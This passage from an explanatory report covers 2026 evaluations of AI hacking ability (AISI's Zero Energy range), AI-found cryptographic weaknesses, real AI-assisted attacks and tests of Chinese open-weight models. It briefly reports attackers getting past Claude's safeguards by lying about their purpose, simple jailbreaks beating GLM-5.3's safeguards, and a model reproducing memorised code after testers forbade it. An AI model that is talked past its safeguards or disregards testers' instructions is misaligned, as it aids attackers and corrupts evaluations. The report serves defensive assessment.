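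This is the most serious flaw in the test, because nobody knows how many runs would have failed at the outer machines. The result therefore does not show that either model could have entered the network as AISI had designed it. The rest of the attack was not trivial, since the models still had to gain control of the research systems. AISI's earlier ranges had also started inside the network on purpose, and real companies misconfigure their routers too, sometimes without noticing. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

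The lack of defenders probably matters at least as much. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team time to act, although a five-hour run could finish overnight. Irregular's results suggest that evasion was one of GPT-6 Astra's weaker skills, so active defenders might have stopped many of the runs.

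AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which protects login credentials, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. Since the goal was to recover a credential, this could have helped the models considerably, but measuring the effect would require repeating the test with the protections on. The systems also had no fixes from September 2026 or later, so they were at least two months behind by the November test. A company that installs fixes promptly would have closed some of the flaws that were open in Zero Energy.

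The goal was also limited to gaining an administrator's credential. After that, a criminal who wants money or secrets must still find and copy valuable files, or disrupt the business. Those steps may be easy by comparison, but AISI did not measure them.

Other differences could make real networks either easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations use cloud services for logins, storage or security, which remove some weaknesses and introduce others. The range also lacked real users who make mistakes and forgotten old systems, both of which often help intruders. But a larger, messier network takes longer to explore and has more false leads.

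The safeguards were off during the test, so the result also does not show what a customer could do with the released product. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports OpenAI's reply that the public version has stricter limits and that customers need separate vetting to use its cyber abilities. An attacker would have to defeat those limits, steal the model or wait for a comparable model without them.

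All these conditions make the test weaker evidence about real break-ins. They weaken the evidence of progress much less, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though it presumably had the same advantages of a router error, old patches and no defenders.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI thinks this because an attacker could get more out of the models than AISI did. Better software around the model could help it organise its work, a larger budget would let it keep trying, and a skilled person could steer it away from dead ends. Working offline may also have held the models back.

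More help could not have raised a success rate of 100 per cent, but it might have made the attacks faster or cheaper, or let the models defeat a harder network. Because both Astra models solved every completed run, Zero Energy now gives only a lower bound on their ability. The same thing had happened in May, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest single tasks.

"Floor" reasonably describes the models' technical ability under the test conditions, but not their minimum success rate against real companies. With a security team watching, Credential Guard on and no router error, that rate could be well below 100 per cent even if an expert were helping the model.

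### Why the range fell on first use

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. According to Engadget, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber progress during the year, but they were still too low.

Part of the problem is the time it takes to build a range. During five months of construction, the length of task that a leading model can handle roughly doubles if time horizons double every 4.7 months, and more than triples if they double every 2.9 months. Designers who aim just beyond the best model at the start may therefore finish with a test that the newest models can already pass. Timing also affected how wrong the forecast looked. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest public model until 3 September, so the range would have remained too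 hard for OpenAI's public models throughout the summer.

A model's success rate on long attacks can also jump suddenly from near zero to near certainty. Suppose a model must complete 20 independent steps to carry out an attack. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it will complete about 1 per cent of its attempts (0.8<sup>20</sup>). At 99 per cent per step, it will complete 82 per cent. Real steps are not independent, and a good model can go back and try another route, but the example shows how a seemingly modest improvement at each step can make the difference between Sol's complete failure and Astra's complete success.

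The difficulty of Zero Energy was especially hard to predict because its designers had not planted a route through it. With a planted route, designers can count the steps and time a person who follows it. The reviewers had found no complete route through Zero Energy, but a model with dozens of hours to experiment might still find one. The router error then made the range easier than the design AISI had used for its forecast. Once AISI has repeated the test without the error, it will be clearer how much of the surprise came from it.

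AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it plans to test other companies' models too. It calls the progress since April "striking" and sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

### The NCSC's advice to organisations

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised every organisation to reconsider its risks. Given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

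That conclusion goes beyond what AISI measured, but Haigh reasoned that Zero Energy may have been better protected than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The attacks would be detectable, but someone would have to react in time for detection to help.

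Even a small share of vulnerable networks would matter because attempts are cheap. If each attempt cost $168 and one network in 20 was breached, each success would cost about $3,400 in model fees. An attacker would also need a model without effective safeguards and, for many targets, a way into the network. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach similar capability during 2027, so safeguards may not be an obstacle for long.

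The NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Much of its practical advice would remove conditions that helped the models in Zero Energy. It advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and put the others behind proper login controls, which makes it harder for attackers to gain a foothold. It also told them to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, not days, monitor their networks continuously, and be ready to isolate a compromised machine while keeping essential services running.

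Other measures limit what an intruder can do with a stolen password. The NCSC recommends at least a second form of identification, and preferably passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device. It also recommends extra protection for administrators' accounts, tested backups, and rehearsals of the response to an attack.

Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new but argued that it has become urgent. The hardest part may be dealing with old equipment that an organisation cannot scan, fix or monitor. The NCSC advises organisations to replace such systems or take them offline if they face the internet, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken into them.

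## November and December 2026: unreleased models find weaknesses in cryptography

On 30 November 2026, the day before AISI published its Zero Energy results, Anthropic released four papers on the mathematics behind a new generation of encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. Both sets of findings came from work with unreleased models, but they are unrelated. The four papers are public, while the companies are keeping the details of the other weaknesses secret.

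### Why a patch cannot fix a mathematical weakness

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely over an open network. Each party shares a public key with everyone and keeps a private key secret. A browser and a website use such keys to agree on a temporary secret, which they then use to scramble their traffic. The owner of a private key can also sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains that attackers who broke the signature algorithms could forge digital passports and driving licences.

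In principle, anyone could work out a private key from the public one, but the calculation would take impossibly long. The two main families of older algorithms, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on problems that are too hard for ordinary computers but that a large quantum computer could solve. Quantum computers use quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, and today's are too small to break real keys. But an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a bigger machine exists, so governments and companies have begun moving to "post-quantum" algorithms.

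Cryptographic software can also have ordinary flaws. *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, responded to headlines that AI had helped crack Kyber, the algorithm that became the US standard ML-KEM. It explained that the researchers had studied a side channel, meaning information that leaks while a device runs the algorithm. Programmers can often stop such a leak by changing the code, whereas a weakness in the mathematics is present in every program that follows the standard correctly. Longer keys may make up for a small weakness, but a serious one requires a different algorithm, which both ends of a connection must support.

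NIST found that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*. One reason is that many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, so an organisation has to update each separately. Some equipment also checks signatures with built-in code that the owner may never be able to change, and the NSA has told operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports. Before the December announcements, the US government had given its most important civilian systems until the end of 2030 to change how they agree on keys and until the end of 2031 to change their signatures. The rest had until 2035.

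### Anthropic's four papers on lattices

ML-KEM and another new US standard, ML-DSA, depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. A typical lattice problem is finding the grid point closest to a position, which is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. Both standards use "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes them more efficient but might help an attacker.

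Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The term describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Polynomial work grows like *n*³ or another fixed power of *n*, and exponential work grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Quasi-polynomial work falls between them and grows like

2<sup>(log₂ *n*)<sup>*c*</sup></sup>

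where *c* is a fixed number greater than 1. When *n* is 512, log₂ *n* is 9. In that case *n*³ is about 134 million, the quasi-polynomial formula with *c* = 2 gives 2<sup>81</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>154</sup>. Cryptographers want every attack to take exponential time, because a modestly longer key then makes the attack vastly harder.

A quasi-polynomial attack can be slower than an exponential one at the sizes people use. In an invented example, one attack needs 2<sup>(log₂ *n*)<sup>3</sup></sup> steps and another needs 2<sup>*n*/5</sup>. At *n* = 512, the first needs 2<sup>729</sup> steps and the second only about 2<sup>102</sup>. The first becomes faster only once *n* reaches about 13,000.

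Anthropic's algorithm has the same limitation. At real key sizes, it is far slower than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* notes that even the quasi-polynomial growth holds only if the keys grow in a certain way.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 outside cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, as saying that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would not be nearly enough against the lowest security levels. IBM helped develop both standards, so it has a stake in them, but the NCSC also dismissed any practical threat. NIST, which published the standards, reviewed Anthropic's work and said on 3 December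 that it remained confident in them.

Anthropic said the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the extra pattern and are less efficient. The papers examine how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Links between problems can support a cryptosystem, because it is probably hard to break if breaking it would also solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

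However, Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices fell. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company calling the main result "a limited signal" that someone could find weaknesses in them in the future. The review group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether improvements could ever make it practical. The group still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old algorithms with far fewer resources. It also recommended systems whose owners can replace an algorithm quickly, and hybrids, which combine two algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

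### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Officials disclosed the other findings first. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which handle classified information, intelligence and weapons, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its reason, quoted in DT Next's *American tech giants release rare joint statement*, was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency said these discoveries and the danger from quantum computers together posed a significant threat. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly said the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat".

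In its report in Hindustan Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*, Reuters said it could not reconcile the two messages. Both could be true, because a weakness may be serious for secrets that must be kept for decades, or for equipment that takes years to replace, without letting anyone read banking traffic this month. But the agencies did not name the affected systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether they meant this. That night a group of large technology companies endorsed the call to move faster. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details.

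On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

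The companies did not name the algorithms. They also did not say whether they had both found the same weaknesses or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NSA listed the new threat "alongside" the quantum one, which suggests that an attack may not need a quantum computer, but the wording is too vague to be sure.

The best confirmation from outside the United States came on 3 December, when Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters that there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Whitehouse gave no details either, but said that post-quantum cryptography already protected 70 per cent of British internet traffic. That figure is reassuring about data in transit, but it is little guide to the security of signatures built into equipment, which the NSA considers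 among the hardest things to update.

| | Lattice papers | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Announced | 30 November | 2 December by US agencies, 5 December by the companies |
| What they concern | Some structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Unnamed algorithms, not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Methods | Published | Withheld |
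| Practical effect | None at real key sizes | No immediate threat, according to the companies and both governments |

The responses differed most on timing. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in several years' time. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms but gave no dates. Britain kept its existing targets, including 1 January 2031 for the most urgent work, and the NCSC restated them on 3 December. The companies know the details, so their haste deserves attention. But their date is weak evidence of when an attack might become practical, because they run mostly modern systems that they can change themselves, unlike a hospital or a defence ministry with decades-old equipment.

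### Fixed tests and open-ended research

The developers found these weaknesses themselves, and it is not publicly known whether any government test would have found them. Most published government tests measure whether a model can do something that a person already knows how to do. Some of the Cybench tasks that the US institute used in 2024 were cryptography puzzles, but the person who writes such a puzzle chooses a weak scheme and knows the solution. A perfect score would show that a model can recognise and exploit such weaknesses, but it would reveal little about whether the model could find a new one in an algorithm that experts have studied for decades.

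Tests without a planted solution come closer to original research. In Zero Energy, for example, the Astra models designed their own experiments to find a route to the goal. AISI had still set that goal and could easily check whether a model had reached it. The NSA's classified benchmark may include original cryptographic research, but nobody outside the process knows.

In open-ended research, nobody knows beforehand whether there is anything to find, and a result can be hard to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described two discoveries, neither of which affected systems in use. Researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data with a shared key.

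The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easy to verify. It ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys. For subtler results such as the AES speed-up, a computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what readers think it means.

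The lattice attack was harder still, because nobody has a quantum computer that can run it. Anthropic published machine-checked proofs of the main claims. These establish the mathematics, but they do not by themselves show how much danger a standard is in. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) stressed that a mathematical assumption can be weakened without breaking a system built on it. The review group's estimates of the resources an attack would need therefore mattered as much as the proofs in judging the danger.

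Anthropic reported that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The review group considered this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search, just as what a failed hacking exercise shows depends on the token budget. The group's statement, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, therefore asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

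Fixed tests remain the better way to compare models, because every model gets the same tasks and testers can finish in days or weeks. Open-ended research may take months, and its outcome depends on luck and on which problems people choose. To learn about dangers its test designers did not foresee, a government could also require developers to report serious discoveries. This requirement would work only if developers looked for weaknesses, recognised what they had found and told officials soon enough, and it could discourage some from looking. The rules would have to define which discoveries count, set a deadline and specify who receives the reports.

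The December disclosures show why those details matter. OpenAI and Anthropic say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders can't check this without the dates. Choosing whom to tell is also delicate, because the NSA may want to keep some flaws secret. The NSA publicly urged a faster switch, which makes these weaknesses less useful for spying. But AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had also asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP. The companies' joint statement did not mention such a request, but it defended the testing and cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

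Private reporting can also alarm the public. Anthropic shared its lattice results with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. In the meantime, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption banks use. Nadim Kobeissi, one of the reviewers, later asked why reassuring the public had been left to people like him. The reviewers needed time to establish that the result was harmless in practice, but Anthropic could then have said so without publishing the method.

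Officials who know the withheld weaknesses could now test whether another model rediscovers them without help. This would be an unusually good fixed test because, as long as the methods stay secret, the model cannot have learned them in training. A success would be a warning that another developer might soon make the same discovery. Officials could test an open-weight model on their own computers, so its developer would learn nothing from the test.

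## By December 2026: what attackers have done with AI

Test scores show what models can do in conditions that testers chose. Real attacks are more direct evidence of harm but harder to interpret. Victims publish little during an investigation, and investigators often have to infer AI's role from signs such as the speed and persistence of the attempts. Investigators know more when the attackers used an AI company's own service, because the company has records.

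### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed one of the earliest cases, which is still among the best documented. A group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

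Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. They got past Claude's safeguards by deceiving it about the purpose of the work, and relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

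Several outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account. The company had not named the victims or published the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. It also had to correct a statement that the model had made thousands of requests per second. The model had made thousands in total, often several per second.

Anthropic could see the attackers' sessions, so there is little reason to doubt that the attackers used the model heavily. The percentage is weaker evidence because it depends on how Anthropic divided the work into parts, and the few decisions left to people may have needed most of the skill. A month later, AISI reported that models could do many separate parts of an attack but struggled to combine them. The campaign suggests that a little human direction could already make up for that weakness.

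### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed.

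TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The Canadian government shut down some of its websites while it installed the fixes. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

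AI clearly helped find these flaws, but there is no comparable evidence that it helped anyone exploit them. The quick fixes and closures may have prevented a wave of attacks, or the flaws may have been harder to use than people feared. Five days is also a short time to look for victims.

### Attacks on three governments

The European Commission detected an intrusion on 22 October and took several applications offline. On 19 November its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" that used a publicly available tool (Help Net Security, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*, 2026). Regnier did not name the tool or the attacker. He said the Commission had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff "as a whole", which leaves open whether the attackers took some employees' data.

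Politico had reported that the tool was ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, the hacking that organisations commission to find their own weaknesses. It connects a language model to hacking tools so that the model can direct much of an attack. The original version went offline in October after reports of misuse, but copies are still available. The FBI says attackers have used it since at least August, and Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and North Korea using it.

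Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, detected an attack on 26 November and took a range of services offline, though payments continued. The department described the attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access and had found no evidence that personal details were compromised, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. Engadget called it "an AI-powered hack", but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that Burnham's statement was an assessment made while the investigation continued, not a forensic finding.

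Canada had the most extensive confirmed breach of the three. On 25 November its foreign ministry discovered that intruders had entered the system for issuing permits for controlled exports such as firearms. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. Officials said the activity in government networks "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI tools. They did not link it to the European or British attacks, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

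| Case | What is established about AI's part | What is only reported or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | The attackers used the model extensively | The share of the work it did |
| PHP flaws | Researchers used AI in the audits that found them | Whether any attacker used AI |
| European Commission | The attackers used a public AI tool, according to the Commission's investigation | That the tool was ARTEX; which model it used |
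| DWP | Nothing beyond an official assessment | The tools, the method and the attacker |
| Canada | Nothing beyond an official assessment | The tools, the method and the attacker |

Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) lists the Canadian and European attacks alongside recent incidents at a US financial crime agency and on Czech government websites. It gives no evidence that the American and Czech incidents involved AI, so they should not count as AI attacks just because they happened in the same weeks.

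### Do high scores predict harm?

The attacks of late 2026 do not seem to have required the abilities that the hardest tests measure. Canadian officials said that many of the techniques and weaknesses were well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. The NCSC, which has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, says the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked.

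According to the NCSC's guidance of 24 November, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, these frameworks look for easy openings such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Attackers often combine them with open models or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The security company Infrawatch found such frameworks on 8,105 machines, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

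These attacks resemble The Last Ones, which involves reused passwords and outdated software, more than Zero Energy or the search for new browser flaws. A top score on the harder tests is therefore a poor guide to this autumn's attacks, though it may be a better guide to later ones, once the same abilities are cheap and widely available.

The NCSC's incident counts show no earlier surge. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. In its review for the previous year, the NCSC reported 429 cases and 204 nationally significant ones. Serious incidents fell in a year when models became much better at hacking, though the NCSC may have changed how it grades incidents, and the count stops just before the rise the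 NCSC has seen since September.

### From a tested ability to an actual attack

Capability tests remove several obstacles that real attackers face. Testers switch off the model's safeguards, while an ordinary customer has to get past refusals, classifiers and account checks. Developers also watch for suspicious activity and can close accounts. The attackers in the Claude Code campaign got past these protections for a time, but Anthropic found and banned them.

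The attacker must next get into the target's network, a step most of AISI's ranges skip. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through one of four routes: public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote-access services. Once inside, the intruder may face a security team, which Zero Energy lacked.

An attacker can partly make up for these obstacles by attacking more targets, so the price of an attack can matter as much as the model's success rate. Suppose an automated campaign tries 10,000 organisations and gets into 2 per cent of them, and defenders stop four out of five intrusions before they do damage. The campaign still has 40 victims. If the cost per target halves, the attacker can try 20,000 organisations for the same money and expect 80 victims, even though the model is no better at hacking.

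### Trials with human attackers

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial of whether the Llama 3 405B model helped people carry out simulated cyberattacks. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half not. Each person first attempted an attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and the model. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced group completed significantly more of the attack phases with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice from the first attack could have made it look more useful, which makes the lack of a clear gain more persuasive.

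RAND's larger trial, which used the leading models of 2025, had a stronger design because it compared people with and without AI, but it could detect only large effects. If half of its 157 participants were novices, each group had about 39 novices. The difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points, which is larger than the 18-point gain for novices on the easiest attack chain.

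The two trials had 219 participants in total and included no model from spring 2026 or later. They provide too little evidence for a firm estimate of uplift, especially for experts, who might gain most by handing over routine work and running more attacks at once. Zero Energy does not help estimate uplift, because no person took part in the attacks.

### Which side gains more

Defenders have found more flaws with AI than attackers are known to have exploited with it. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A British pilot, Project DROMOS, found hundreds of possible flaws in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. A software maker's fix protects every customer who installs it, while an attacker has to exploit each victim separately.

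Defenders do not always need the best model either. After its trials on public code, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it. The best results came from teams that gave models narrow tasks within a larger process and had people check the findings.

A Security, an Israeli company that uses AI to look for weaknesses, compared seven models on purpose-built web applications, each with 14 planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws per run, more than any other model. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, against $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These prices leave out part of the cost of a full scan, and finding a planted flaw in a small application is easier than finding a new one in a browser. But the attacks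 the NCSC describes also rely on easy weaknesses, and a cheap model may be good enough to find those.

Defenders have more trouble than attackers in acting on what they find. An attacker loses little if an automated tool crashes the target, while a hospital that lets an agent change its systems risks stopping its own work. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will grow and that automated defence might not keep up unless organisations approach it differently. Chismon suggests starting agents on low-risk actions, such as advising a person. Cyber Shield, Britain's planned national system of automated defence, is a five-year programme.

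Nobody has measured the net effect, but the evidence suggests it differs between organisations. A company that writes its own software and can fix it within hours probably gains from AI, while one with old equipment and exposed services probably loses, because attackers can now find its weaknesses with little effort and it cannot repair them any faster. The autumn attacks suggest that many public bodies are closer to the second kind.

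### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Screening gives a government the most influence when the developer cooperates and can still change or delay the release. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which the American and British governments cannot delay or recall. CAISI still tests these models. Officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing assessments, but it published results for three Chinese models between July and September, so either the halt was short or it did not cover them.

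The results are often expressed as a lag, the time since the leading closed models first performed as well. The latest assessment, from 17 September, covers GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in August. CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

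CAISI and AISI tested the previous model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model as an online service and four days before the planned publication of its parameters. The earlier assessments cover Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI finished testing on 8 July, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the subject of The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

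| Model | CAISI's assessment | Cyber results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Most capable open-weight model to date | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with AISI | 32% on ExploitBench; 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones on average | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 24% on ExploitBench; 11 of 32 steps on The Last Ones; similar to Claude Opus 4.6 overall | About 4 months |
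| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Closer to GPT-5 than to the leading models of spring 2026 | About 8 months, across all subjects |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 had in its first published results in April, but GPT-5.5 got further on average, completing about 22 steps to Kimi K3's 17. Opus 4.6, a model five months older than Kimi K3, averaged 16. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best American models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Its score of 32 per cent reflects progress through the earlier stages.

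Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on single tasks but nearly seven on AISI's cyber ranges. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index and found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI did. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but that estimate also covers mathematics, science and other subjects. On AISI's single cyber tasks, the model was five months behind.

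*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if buyers worry about its rival's safeguards, but Irregular also tested the model and found that it refused none of the offensive tasks.

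Irregular measured a wider gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to, so some of its scores on other tests may be too high.

### Screening as a source of warning

Restrictions on closed models cannot work permanently, but they give defenders time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. Defenders can also use screening results to judge roughly what to prepare for. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a Risky Business newsletter, argues instead that there is little point in holding a closed model back if open-weight models will soon match it.

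A lag of a few months can also mean a substantial difference in ability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading model can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in April 2026, within days of Anthropic's announcement. Defenders then had about four months before the August release of GLM-5.3, which anyone could download and which got results similar to Mythos Preview's on Anthropic's exploit test. GLM-5.3 was still well short of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's broader index, so defenders may have had longer to prepare for other kinds of attack.

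A late warning leaves less time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI reported nearly three months later, on 1 December, that the model had solved Zero Energy. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one of similar ability would appear between early January and early April 2027, one to four months after AISI's report. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027, which is consistent with the estimate but allows for a longer wait.

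The lag might grow, because AISI does not know whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in closed ones. Chinese policy may also slow the supply of open models with hacking ability. China's commerce ministry has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of recent models and that Alibaba has kept the parameters of its latest flagship private. If these developers only trained their models to refuse, users could often undo the change on a downloaded copy. Restoring abilities that the developers left out would require further training, which takes more skill and money.

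In a few months, an organization can install fixes, take unnecessary services off the internet and strengthen logins, but it can rarely replace an old system that cannot accept fixes.

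## September to December 2026: should screening be public and compulsory?

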